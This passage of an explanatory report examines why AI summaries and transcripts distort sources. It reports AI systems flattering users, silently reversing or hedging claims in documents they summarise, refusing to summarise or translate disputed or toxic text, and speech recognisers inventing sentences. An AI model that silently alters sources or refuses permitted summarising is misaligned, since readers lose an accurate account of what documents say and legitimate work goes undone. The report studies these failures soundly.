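Evidence from October 2026 suggests that a wish for approval is not the whole explanation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models often adopted a claim in the prompt whether or not the user was the one who believed it. They were more likely to do so if the prompt described the claim's source as reliable, and when such a source contradicted the user, they agreed with the source more often. This is encouraging for summaries, because the prompt normally contains the record itself, so the patient's own words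 could counteract the doctor's guess.

All these experiments tested answers to questions. None asked a model to summarise the same record for users with different opinions, which would directly test whether people get the summary they hope for. Models' tendency to agree with users is a plausible cause of distorted summaries, but there is little direct evidence for this.

There is better evidence that people like the agreeable version when they use it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which now has successors. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one kept its usual behaviour. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers in an automated test, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most agreeable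 version 9%.

The researchers then had 200 people each talk to one of the four versions about subjects such as a four-day working week. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they did not rate the two agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. A company choosing between the four based on satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate version, but would have had no reason to make the ordinary one more flattering.

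People may have disliked being contradicted more than they disliked accuracy, and most claims about a four-day week are hard to judge as right or wrong. In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, so the more agreeable advice did no measurable harm to the emails.

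### Google's AI headlines

Product testing can favour an appealing version even if nobody retrains the model. A company shows different versions to different users, measures how they respond and keeps the one that does best.

Google Discover is a feed of articles on Android phones and in Google's app. Google began testing AI summaries there in 2025 and later added AI headlines. It first called the headlines a "small UI experiment" for some users, according to the technology site Android Authority. In January 2026 it told The Verge that they were now a feature. Google said the feature "performs well for user satisfaction", according to 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*.

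Reporters had already found many false headlines. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* describes one case, in which an Ars Technica article warned readers not to expect Valve's new Steam Machine to be as cheap as a console, but Discover gave it the headline "Steam Machine price revealed". In another case, the original headline said that one AMD graphics card was outselling Nvidia's whole RTX 50 series at a German retailer. Discover changed it to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", which omits that the comparison covered sales at only one retailer.

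The errors continued after the test ended. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) cites the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", which Discover used to promote a PCMag article reporting the opposite. 9to5Google found the headline "Free GPU & Amazon Scams" on a story that contained no scams and was about a customer who cancelled an order for a graphics card and received it anyway.

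Google replied that the headline belongs to an overview of a topic that several sites have covered, and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline". If so, the headline should be compared with all of those articles together, and it could be faithful to the group but differ from the one article a reporter checked. But CJR points out that these titles look like ordinary headlines and often link to just one story. In those cases, Google's distinction makes little difference to a reader misled by the headline.

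Google gave no satisfaction figures in its statement and did not explain how it measured satisfaction. Most measures would miss this kind of error, because someone who reads that the drone ban is over and scrolls on has no reason to be dissatisfied. The reporters' examples don't give an error rate, since reporters naturally chose the worst ones. Most AI headlines in Discover may be accurate, and users may like them for that reason.

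Satisfaction tests can also favour better information. In February 2026 Google announced a change to how Discover selects articles, meant to reduce sensational content and clickbait (Google, 2026). It said people in its tests found the feed "more useful and worthwhile" afterwards. However, the change concerned which publishers' articles appear. The Decoder had noted that some of the AI headlines were the kind of thing Google tells publishers to avoid in its own rules for Discover.

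Google has also tried AI-written headlines in ordinary search results, but told CJR it had no plans to introduce them more widely. Sharma (2026), in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less*, reports that by September Google was testing a "Dive deeper" button in Discover, which opens an AI overview of the topic with links to related coverage instead of taking the user straight to the article. If fewer people reach the article, fewer will notice errors in the overview.

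### Readers who settle for less accuracy

Some people know AI answers contain mistakes and use them anyway. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews that Northwestern University researchers conducted with 20 people. All 20 preferred looking for information with AI to going directly to a news publisher. They knew the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes.

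The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, found much the same when it interviewed 53 people in the United States and India in October 2025. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them had worried about inaccurate, outdated or partial information, but none had stopped using chatbots because of it. They liked the chatbots' speed, short sentences, tidy layout, lack of advertisements and upbeat tone.

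Neither study shows how common this attitude is. CNTI recruited only people who used chatbots at least once a week, so it did not interview anyone who had given up on them after a bad mistake.

It is also unclear how much these readers know about what they are giving up. They know that some answers are wrong, but not which ones or how many. Many treat a cited source as a guarantee. The people CNTI interviewed rarely felt the need to open the links and mostly assumed that the answer matched them. At least one person in the Northwestern study called trust a "transitive property", reasoning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited CNN. That reasoning works only if the answer is faithful to CNN's story.

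In a larger survey, readers reported checking more often than this. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of people across 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% use chatbots for news at all, so the 4% represents more than two-fifths of users. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how often they check sources.

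The same survey suggests that many users get something they need. Asked why they used chatbots for news, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation, 39% said it was faster, and 36% said they used them to summarise complicated stories. A quick summary with a small mistake may well be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have read nothing.

A faithful summary may still not be useful, because readers need different things from the same record. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, asked 20 volunteers, including nurses, researchers and students, to submit questions from their own work and choose between summaries that answered them. Standard automatic measures of summary quality agreed poorly with the volunteers' choices. A developer who relied only on those measures would miss much of what makes a summary worth reading.

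Still, a reader's satisfaction is limited evidence that a summary is accurate. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people usually verified an answer when the stakes were high or when it conflicted with what they already believed. An error that fits a reader's expectations can therefore easily pass, such as a definite "stopped" in a note read by a doctor who already suspects it. The satisfied reader is also not always the person the summary affects. A doctor may be pleased with a crisp note that leads to the wrong treatment for the patient.

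### Changing what raters are asked

If raters can see the record and have to score fidelity separately, preference training can reward the faithful version instead. In the worked example, B leads A by 0.24. Suppose a checker compares each summary with the recording, catches B's invented nausea half the time and never objects to A. Deducting 1 point from the reward for each error found would lower B's average score by 0.5, leaving it 0.26 behind A. At the same penalty weight of 0.1, training would then divide B's odds over A by about 13.

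With separate scores, a developer can give fidelity more weight in medical notes than in film reviews and tell users what the weights are.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people who have the source tend to favour more faithful summaries. Ye and colleagues showed that even imperfect automatic checks can provide a useful training signal, at least for small models, if the developer discards the cases where the checks disagree.

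Adding a box for fidelity to the rating form probably isn't enough. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues were looking for specific errors and still missed many in confident texts. They also marked more factual errors in answers paired with the wrong question, which suggests that their general impression affected what should have been a separate judgement. The researchers think precise instructions, examples and knowledgeable raters would help, but all of these cost more than a quick vote.

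The checks also have to improve as the models do. *TrueBrief* (2026) used preference training to make three small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, more faithful. The training worked best with high-quality examples that included both contradictions of the source and additions to it. The larger models made fewer errors but were worse at detecting hallucinations in their own summaries, perhaps because the remaining errors were subtler. If human raters have the same difficulty, a checking process that catches enough errors today could fall below the break-even point with a better model.

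## Why do models soften or correct sources without saying so?

Developers train models not only to suit readers' tastes but also to avoid spreading false medical claims, insults or stereotypes. This makes sense when a model answers a question, but it can lead the model to soften or correct a document when someone only wants to know what the document says.

Suppose a leaflet in a waiting room says that a large study has proved that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. This advice is dangerous because sleeping on the back lowers the risk of sudden infant death. A nurse pastes the text into a chatbot and asks for a one-sentence summary. If the chatbot answers, "A large study has proved that babies sleep most safely on their backs", it gives sound advice but misreports the leaflet, and the nurse has no reason to throw the leaflet away.

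### The same document with a different claim

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, published in October 2026, Pardis Zahraei and three colleagues at the University of Illinois measured how often models soften or correct sources without saying so. They built 940 pairs of documents, averaging about 264 words per document. The documents in each pair are identical except for one claim, which both present as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one document, the claim is something models accept, such as that babies should sleep on their backs. In the other, it is something they reject, such as that babies should sleep on their stomachs.

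Of the 940 pairs, 386 cover safety topics: health misinformation, false science and prejudice about groups of people. Another 248 cover mathematics and plain facts, and 306 cover contested questions in politics, history and science.

The researchers asked 22 versions of models from eight families to summarise each document in one sentence. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers used in May 2026, and open models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek have all released newer models since. Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, then sorted the summaries into eight types. Applied to the leaflet, they look like this:

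| Response | Example | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | A large study proved that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Loaded wording | A study falsely claims that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
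| Added correction | A study proved that stomach sleeping is safest. However, babies should sleep on their backs. | No |
| Recasting | This appears to be a satirical or hypothetical study. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. | No |
| Silent reversal | A large study proved that babies sleep most safely on their backs. | No |

The main measure is the *FaithGap*:

FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the model accepts the claim − share when it rejects the claim

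Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of the documents with accepted claims and 66.7% of those with rejected ones. This gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest among the 22 models. The smallest was 3.8 points, for a small version of Tülu 3 trained without safety examples. On the contested questions, where models have no firm belief for a document to contradict, every model's gap was close to zero.

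The gap tends to grow with model size. It was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. A larger model may recognise false claims more reliably, and its developers may also have trained it harder to avoid them.

A model with a large gap does not necessarily mislead people. On safety topics, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents with rejected claims and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. GPT-4o had a smaller overall gap, 20.5 points, but silently reversed the claim in 14.5% of the same documents. A refusal is unhelpful, but it is better for the reader than a silent reversal because the reader knows about it.

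Asking models for the source's own words did not always help. When told to extract a study's main conclusion exactly as the document stated it, most models had small gaps, but Claude's rose to 45.4 points.

### What preference training changed

Tülu 3 has public versions from successive stages of training, which show when the problem appears. The table compares the 70-billion-parameter model before and after preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO). The last three rows cover only safety topics.

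| Tülu 3 70B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to accepted claims | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Faithful to rejected claims | 92.9% | 65.5% |
| FaithGap | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| Rejected safety claims: faithful | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Rejected safety claims: hedged | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Rejected safety claims: silently reversed | 6.2% | 46.9% |

Silent reversals rose from about 24 of the 386 safety documents to 181. A later training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, left the overall gap almost unchanged at 31.4 points.

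In this model, hedging was rare before preference training and slightly more common afterwards, so the new reversals mostly replaced faithful summaries. These figures don't support the claim by Zahraei and colleagues that the training removed the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the changes visible.

The preference data may explain why models soften or correct sources without saying so. If raters comparing two summaries choose the more harmless one, they will reject a faithful summary of a harmful document, and the model will learn to avoid writing such summaries. Three further experiments test parts of this explanation.

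One experiment compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model retrained with the Tülu 3 recipe, one with all the data and the other without the examples in which an answer refused, warned or softened something for safety reasons. Leaving these examples out reduced the gap on safety topics from 40.4 to 32.9 points. But the gap on mathematics and plain facts grew from 20.8 to 25.0, so the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2. The model's score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4.

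The safety examples therefore account for less than a fifth of the gap on safety topics, and removing them has serious downsides. Some of the rest may come from ordinary training to give correct answers. That would explain why models also "corrected" documents with harmless mistakes, such as a wrong integral.

Another experiment tested the reward model released by Tülu 3's developers on pairs of answers written from templates, one faithful to the document and one not. The reward model scored the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of the pairs on safety topics and 97.4% of those on contested questions, so it does not simply teach models to override their sources. But it scored the faithful answer higher in only half of the pairs on health misinformation, and in only 23.1% of those on plain facts, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth.

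When the researchers repeated the test with model-written answers instead of templates, the preference for faithful answers on safety topics disappeared. They think this is because the models' unfaithful answers were fluent, well-organised corrections, whereas the template versions were crude. If they are right, a correction can be preferred to a faithful report partly because it reads well.

Finally, they took the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 from before preference training and trained it on 1,119 rebuilt preference pairs, in which a faithful summary of a disputed source ranked above an unfaithful one. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points of the version trained on the usual pairs.

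This result is promising, but the same model had a gap of only 6.3 points before any preference training, so some or all of the improvement could come from leaving out the usual pairs rather than adding the new ones. The researchers also did not measure whether the retrained model was as safe and capable as the ordinary one.

### Invented studies and real posts

The main test used unusual documents, each of which gave an invented study full institutional backing, however absurd its conclusion. When the researchers asked Claude to reason step by step before summarising, it was faithful to only 10.3% of the rejected claims and 42.4% of the accepted ones. It often described the documents as fabricated, which they were, or as satirical. A real document from a real publisher might arouse less suspicion.

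The model seems to have judged faithfulness fairly well. On a sample of 100 outputs, it agreed every time with the majority of five people. But the people and the model followed the same rules, including a questionable one that counts "according to the document" as hedging and therefore as unfaithful. Under that rule, "According to the leaflet, babies sleep most safely on their stomachs" would be unfaithful, even though it gives the nurse the leaflet's exact claim and its source.

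That rule matters most in the test on real material, in which researchers gave seven models 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which now have successors. When the models were simply asked for a summary, between 37% and 46% of each model's outputs counted as unfaithful. Hedging was the most common reason, affecting 23–34% of the summaries. Only two of 4,592 responses, with and without step-by-step reasoning, silently reversed the claim.

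The researchers suggest that models soften the claims in informal posts instead of reversing them because the posts state their claims less forcefully than the invented studies did. They describe the rates as a lower bound, but the actual rate could be lower. They had no matching posts with true claims, so some of the hedging may be caution that models would apply to any anonymous post.

The 46.9% figure for Tülu 3 shows that training can produce many silent reversals, but it does not estimate how often people encounter them.

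### Summaries that are calmer than their sources

A summary can keep every claim in a document and still soften it by removing its emotion. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with summaries from three AI browsers. On average, 34.8% of negative articles had a more neutral summary, while 8.8% of neutral articles had a more negative one. The summaries toned down the anger in 56.1% of angry articles and added anger to 2.3% of the others. The difference was smaller for fear, with summaries less fearful than the original for 21.2% of fearful articles and more fearful for 11.7% of the others.

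A hospital reading a patient's complaint needs to know how angry the patient was, even though many readers may prefer calmer news. Some of the lost emotion probably comes from shortening, since a writer with one sentence to fill will usually keep the event and drop the adjectives. Models don't always flatten the tone. The essays they revised for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* became more emotional, with 17–53% more words associated with trust.

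In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) attribute the neutral tone of summaries to preference training. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both now old, to summarise Reddit posts and news stories, and used automatic classifiers to score how positive or negative the summaries were. The scores varied less after preference training, meaning more summaries were close to neutral. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the ones written after preference training more neutral.

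The researchers conclude that the main cause is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is surprising, because the starting model's summaries were more emotional than the trained model's, and a heavier penalty should keep the trained model closer to the starting one.

Suppose the starting model writes emotional and neutral summaries equally often, and the reward model scores neutral ones 0.1 higher. The middle column uses the formula from the previous section to give the share of emotional summaries that should remain after training. The last column gives the variation in tone that Krasitskii and colleagues measured.

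| Penalty weight | Emotional summaries expected | Variation measured |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.210 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 0.184 |
| 0.10 | 27% | 0.121 |
| 0.20 | 38% | 0.073 |

The formula predicts more emotion as the penalty gets heavier, but the researchers measured less. Their measurements may still be right, because real training only approximates the formula, but the penalty's pull towards the starting model cannot explain them. The researchers argue that the penalty suppresses rare words, and that emotional words are often rare. The penalty does discourage a model from using such words more than the starting model did, but that does not explain why the model would use them less.

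They also say that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression of emotional words, but in their table, 82% is the share of the penalty's effects on those words that were negative. The equivalent figures were 58% for the reward and 75% for a mechanism that limits the size of each training step. The three figures add up to far more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. An earlier paper by the same researchers with a very similar set-up, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), does divide up the total and attributes 62% of it to the penalty.

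The best evidence for their explanation is that loosening the penalty only on emotional words raised the variation in tone from 0.121 to 0.158, or to 0.167 with a stronger adjustment. But they don't report loosening it on other words instead, so the result doesn't show that emotional words were the reason.

Research on the variety of models' answers, a related question, suggests that the reward is the more likely cause. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), training a model to maximize reward concentrates its output on a few high-scoring answers, and a lighter penalty makes this worse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves that the penalty preserves some of the starting model's variety. In one experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small Qwen2.5 model trained with a heavy penalty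 kept as much variety as it started with.

None of these three studies measured emotional tone. But if raters disagree about how much emotion a summary should have, a neutral summary may be the safest choice, and a reward model would learn to score it higher. Krasitskii and colleagues accept that the reward model may contribute.

### How to report a claim and disagree with it

A model may have good reason to intervene when a source is dangerous. The person asking about the leaflet might be a tired parent rather than a nurse. A summary also removes signs that the source is unreliable, such as spelling mistakes or an advertisement on the back, so a sentence beginning "A large study proved" could be more convincing than the leaflet.

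Zahraei and colleagues argue that models should be faithful to a document when people ask what it says, but should intervene when people ask what to do, such as whether to drink bleach. The distinction is useful, but people sometimes ask what a document says in order to decide what to do. A parent, for example, may want a summary to decide how to put a baby to bed.

However, many people need to know what a false or offensive document says. A fact-checker has to quote a claim before disputing it, and a doctor may need to know what a patient has been reading. The model may also be wrong, since a genuine discovery made after its training can look just like misinformation.

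Silently reversing the leaflet's advice doesn't reliably protect the parent. A parent who believes the leaflet recommends sleeping on the back might give the leaflet to a friend, who then reads the original advice.

Refusing is more honest than silently softening a source, but it can defeat the purpose of the request. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes a system that translates posts into English so that a filter can check them for toxicity. Models with safety training, including Llama 3, sometimes refused to translate toxic posts, so those posts never reached the filter meant to catch them.

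A separate, visible disclaimer meets both needs:

> The leaflet says a large study has proved that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. [Note: this contradicts medical advice, which is to put babies to sleep on their backs.]

The first sentence is faithful to the leaflet, and the note is accurate. The nurse learns that the leaflet must be removed, and the parent gets the warning. If the model is mistaken, the reader can ignore the note and still know what the leaflet says. Writing "The leaflet falsely claims" also reveals the disagreement, but it mixes the model's judgment with the report of the leaflet.

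Some models already add a separate disclaimer when they summarize rejected claims, though not often. Gemma 3 27B did so in 24.4% of its summaries of rejected claims on safety topics. Across all topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 2.1% of rejected claims and GPT-4o for 0.2%.

Telling a model to be faithful can discourage disclaimers. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 models to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. This instruction raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to rejected claims from 78.6% to 96.1%, and Claude's from 66.7% to 75.5%, but four of the 15 models became less faithful. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported prejudiced claims and added a disclaimer. When the instruction ruled out disclaimers, the model's faithfulness to those claims fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

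The instruction didn't stop all silent reversals either. One document said that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, but GPT-4o reported that the study had found "consistent evidence refuting the claim". It might work better to ask for the source's claim first and any objection in a separate note, but the researchers didn't test this.

Disclaimers also have weaknesses. Someone who copies the first sentence of a summary into a file may leave the disclaimer behind, and readers who see one on every summary may stop reading them. If the source contains instructions for making a weapon, a disclaimer isn't enough, and the model should leave the instructions out and tell the reader it has done so.

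## Why do transcription systems write words nobody said?

Preference training may explain some unfaithful summaries, but speech recognisers can invent fluent sentences without it. OpenAI trained Whisper, the recogniser that researchers have studied most, to reproduce existing transcripts, without asking raters which version they preferred. The sentences it invents can end up in summaries and medical notes, which are often based on transcripts.

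### Sound and expectation

A recogniser chooses between possible texts by how well each fits the sound and how likely each is in the first place. Likelihood helps when words sound alike. For example, the name of the drug may settle whether a doctor meant a dose of "fifteen" or "fifty".

Older recognisers calculated the two separately and multiplied them. For two possible texts, A and B:

odds of A over B = (how much better A fits the sound) × (how much likelier A is as text)

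Suppose a patient says "I stopped the tablets most days", but "I stopped the tablets in March" is 20 times more likely as text. A clear recording might fit the patient's real words 1,000 times better, making them 50 times more likely overall. If a door slams over the last two words, the recording might fit the real words only twice as well, making "in March" 10 times more likely. If the recording is silent at that point, it fits both versions equally well, so the system's choice depends only on which is more likely as text.

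Whisper uses one network to process sound and write text. Its encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a numerical description. Its decoder then writes the text piece by piece, using that description and the words it has already written, much as a language model does. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) attributes the invented text to this design. When the sound contains little usable information, the decoder still writes fluent text because it was trained to. It is also bad at stopping, which it must do immediately to leave a silence blank.

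If this explanation is right, recognisers that rely less on earlier text should invent fewer fluent sentences. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*. They ran two NVIDIA recognisers, both of which now have successors, on 10,058 recordings, most of them degraded by echo, gaps or poor phone lines. One labels each slice of sound without using the text it has already produced, while the other uses that text.

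The researchers picked out transcripts that differed sharply from the correct text and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify which were fluent but off the subject. There was one among 185 from the first recogniser and eight among 116 from the second. In one of the eight, "things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" became "things about her that look like a diamond sword". From a sample of the remaining transcripts, the researchers estimated that this selection had missed about 28 more from the second recogniser, which would still be fewer than four in every thousand recordings.

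The difference is in the expected direction, but the two recognisers also had different training data, so their design may not be the cause. Sayed and colleagues then disabled parts of each network. Without the last stage of the encoder, the recognisers produced garbled fragments or endless repetition. None of the 354 outputs the researchers classified across these experiments was a fluent invention. Losing information about the sound is therefore not enough to make a recogniser produce a convincing false sentence.

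### Whisper and people with aphasia

The best-known measurement of these errors, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested Whisper on recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The test used more than 13,000 clips, according to Zolkepli's summary, and about 1% of the transcriptions, or roughly 130, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. *Careless Whisper* classed 38% of these inventions, about 50, as harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority.

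In one recording discussed by Koenecke and colleagues, the speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed that correctly, then added a rambling passage that included the words "he killed a number of people".

The 1% is a rate per clip, so a longer recording is more likely to contain invented words. If each clip had an independent 1% chance of containing them, a recording as long as 60 clips would have about a 45% chance. In reality the chances were uneven, and Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions for people whose recordings had longer stretches without speech, which are common in aphasia. The people most likely to have invented words attributed to them may therefore also be among those who find it hardest to correct the errors.

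OpenAI said Whisper approached "human level robustness and accuracy", according to an Associated Press investigation of its invented text and its use in hospitals (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Other recognisers seem to have invented less. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text in smaller tests of competing services, according to The Freelance's *Don't Whisper it*. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* found that Whisper large-v2, a 2022 version, invented content in 57 of 200 transcripts. None of the nine other tools, including OpenAI's later GPT-4o Transcribe, did so more than once.

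### Thanks for watching

Invented words are easy to count in recordings without speech, because the correct transcript is empty. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) collected 301,317 such recordings, including traffic, animal noises, hiss and silence. Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them.

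About a quarter of these inventions were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Whisper also inserted credits for subtitles by the Amara.org community. The researchers attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts, which often end with them.

The sound itself had little influence on the words. When the researchers cut or extended 200 of the files to different lengths, the same sound often produced different text. Invented words appeared in 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions.

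Barański and colleagues also added noises before, after or on both sides of 80 spoken clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. When the noises lasted 30 seconds, 44.5% of the transcripts contained repetition loops or phrases from a list of those Whisper is known to invent. This test is closer to real use than a file with no speech, although few consultations include half a minute of noise.

Zolkepli's results from September 2026 were worse. The same version of Whisper wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. The two studies used different sounds and settings, so the difference doesn't show a trend. OpenAI has released newer transcription models, but people still download large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month.

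Some newer services handle silence much better. For *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues tested dictation systems in October and early November 2026. They work for a company that makes dictation software, but they published their English recordings and all the transcripts. On ten clips without speech, OpenAI's older hosted service, Whisper-1, wrote text every time, mostly "you" or "Thank you for watching." Its streaming successor, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, wrote nothing for any of them.

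### Fixes that delete real speech

A developer can search finished transcripts for a list of known inventions and delete any matches. Barański and colleagues did this and also removed repetition loops, which brought their measured rate of inventions to zero. But they measured inventions by looking for those same loops and phrases, so a rate near zero was almost guaranteed. They had also left very common expressions off the list to avoid deleting real speech, so the filter misses "thank you", the most frequent invention.

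Another fix is a *voice activity detector*, a small program that finds the parts of a recording with speech in them, so the recogniser receives only those parts. In the test by Barański and colleagues, a popular detector called Silero cut the rate of detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%.

The detector can also throw away quiet speech. When Mansoor and colleagues sent Whisper large-v3 the full audio of 16 whispered messages, it missed 1.8% of the words. When Silero first removed what it classed as silence, Whisper missed 44.6%. Silero also caused a smaller loss in recordings of 107 other people whispering a standard passage. A different detector, TEN, removed hardly any of the whispered messages, but Whisper still wrote text for two of the ten clips without speech. It wrote nothing for those ten clips when Silero was used.

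Some commercial services also leave out whispered words. Zoom Scribe and two AssemblyAI models omitted 26–28% of them, while seven other systems omitted no more than 3%. The AssemblyAI models cut off the end of four of the 16 messages. Such omissions are hard to spot because a transcript that stops early can still look complete. In a consultation, a patient might lower their voice when saying what matters most.

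Retraining the recogniser can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. It seems to have learned to write less in general rather than to tell speech from silence.

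Zolkepli therefore added synthetic speech to the training data, containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. A model that trains on both silence labelled as blank and a voice saying "thank you for watching" labelled with those words has to use the sound to tell them apart. The best version wrote words on only one of the 42 room-noise clips, and the share of real phrases it recovered rose to 82.7%. It still wrote words on 47.8% of the real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9%.

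An earlier attempt, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), trained Whisper to produce verbatim transcripts. On the AphasiaBank recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had found invented text, the retrained model invented nothing harmful, but it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. Its developers removed the repeats by deleting any piece of text that supposedly took less than a twentieth of a second to say.

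### One sentence, two correct transcripts

Developers usually compare recognisers by *word error rate* (WER). A program lines up the output with a correct transcript, called the reference, and counts the words that are wrong, missing or extra:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the reference

The result depends on which transcript counts as correct. For the patient's sentence from the first section, "I, I stopped the tablets, well, most days, since March," the verbatim reference has ten words and the clean one has eight.

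| Output | WER against the verbatim reference | WER against the clean reference |
|---|---|---|
| I I stopped the tablets well most days since March | 0% | 25% (two extra) |
| I stopped the tablets most days since March | 20% (two missing) | 0% |
| I stopped the tablets since March | 40% (four missing) | 25% (two missing) |

The first and last outputs get the same score against the clean reference, although one keeps a stumble and a filler and the other drops "most days". WER gives every word the same weight, so a good score doesn't show that a transcript kept the words that matter. WER also can't measure invented text on silent recordings, because it divides by the number of words in the reference, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) instead checks whether Whisper writes anything for these recordings.

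The choice of reference transcript also has a large effect on standard tests. Wagner and colleagues compared verbatim and clean transcripts of the same recordings, with no mistakes in either. The two versions differed by 3.7% on a collection of TED talks and 12.1% on a collection of meetings, where people stumble and restart more often. On the meetings, about 60% of Whisper's reported errors were differences of style.

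Many speech recognisers have no fixed style because their training data mixes verbatim transcripts with clean ones, which leave out hesitations. Wagner and colleagues trained versions of Whisper-medium, an older model, on different mixtures of the two. When between 15% and 85% of the examples were verbatim, the models sometimes included hesitations and sometimes dropped them, and users could not control which. Labelling each training example as verbatim or clean solved most of this problem, because users could then ask for either style.

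Some commercial services now offer that choice. Mansoor and colleagues had one person read 106 English messages aloud, 73 of them in a quiet room. They kept two references for each message: the script, which shows what the speaker meant to send, and a corrected version that includes the reader's repeats, slips and restarts. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime each have a default setting and one that tidies speech. Their error rates on the 73 quiet messages were:

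| System and setting | WER against the script | WER against what the reader said |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini, clean-up | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| ElevenLabs, default | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| ElevenLabs, clean-up | 5.1% | 4.5% |

Gemini's clean-up setting scores much better than its default when transcripts are compared with the script, and slightly worse when they are compared with the words spoken. The second difference is small enough to be chance, and it reversed when the researchers prepared the reference transcript of the speech under stricter rules. The results show that the clean-up setting loses its advantage when the aim is to record what the person said, but they don't show that it is less accurate than the default.

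ElevenLabs' clean-up setting did better than its default on both measures. The default added many words that the reader never said, and the clean-up setting seems to have removed these along with the reader's actual repeats. The test probably understates the effect of tidying on ordinary conversation, because people stumble less when reading a script, and neither reference included fillers such as "um".

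People who dictate an email usually want the transcript tidied. In *AgenticASR*, Jiang, Qiang and colleagues (2026) define the task as removing fillers and abandoned corrections, keeping everything in the speaker's final message, and leaving speech that is already clean unchanged. If someone says "Mary" and then explains that it ends in "ie", the result should be "Marie". Their test includes 129 recordings that need no tidying, so a system that edits unnecessarily loses points.

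Leaving out words that speakers correct could be a mistake in a medical record or a police interview. Suppose a patient says, "I took ten, no, two of the tablets." The clean transcript shows only the two, but a doctor worried about an overdose would want to know about the ten.

Ignoring a correction can be just as misleading. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a mock consultation from Fox, Markham and colleagues' audit of three medical scribes. The clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead, but one scribe's note recorded the splint as applied.

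### Ontario's approved medical scribes

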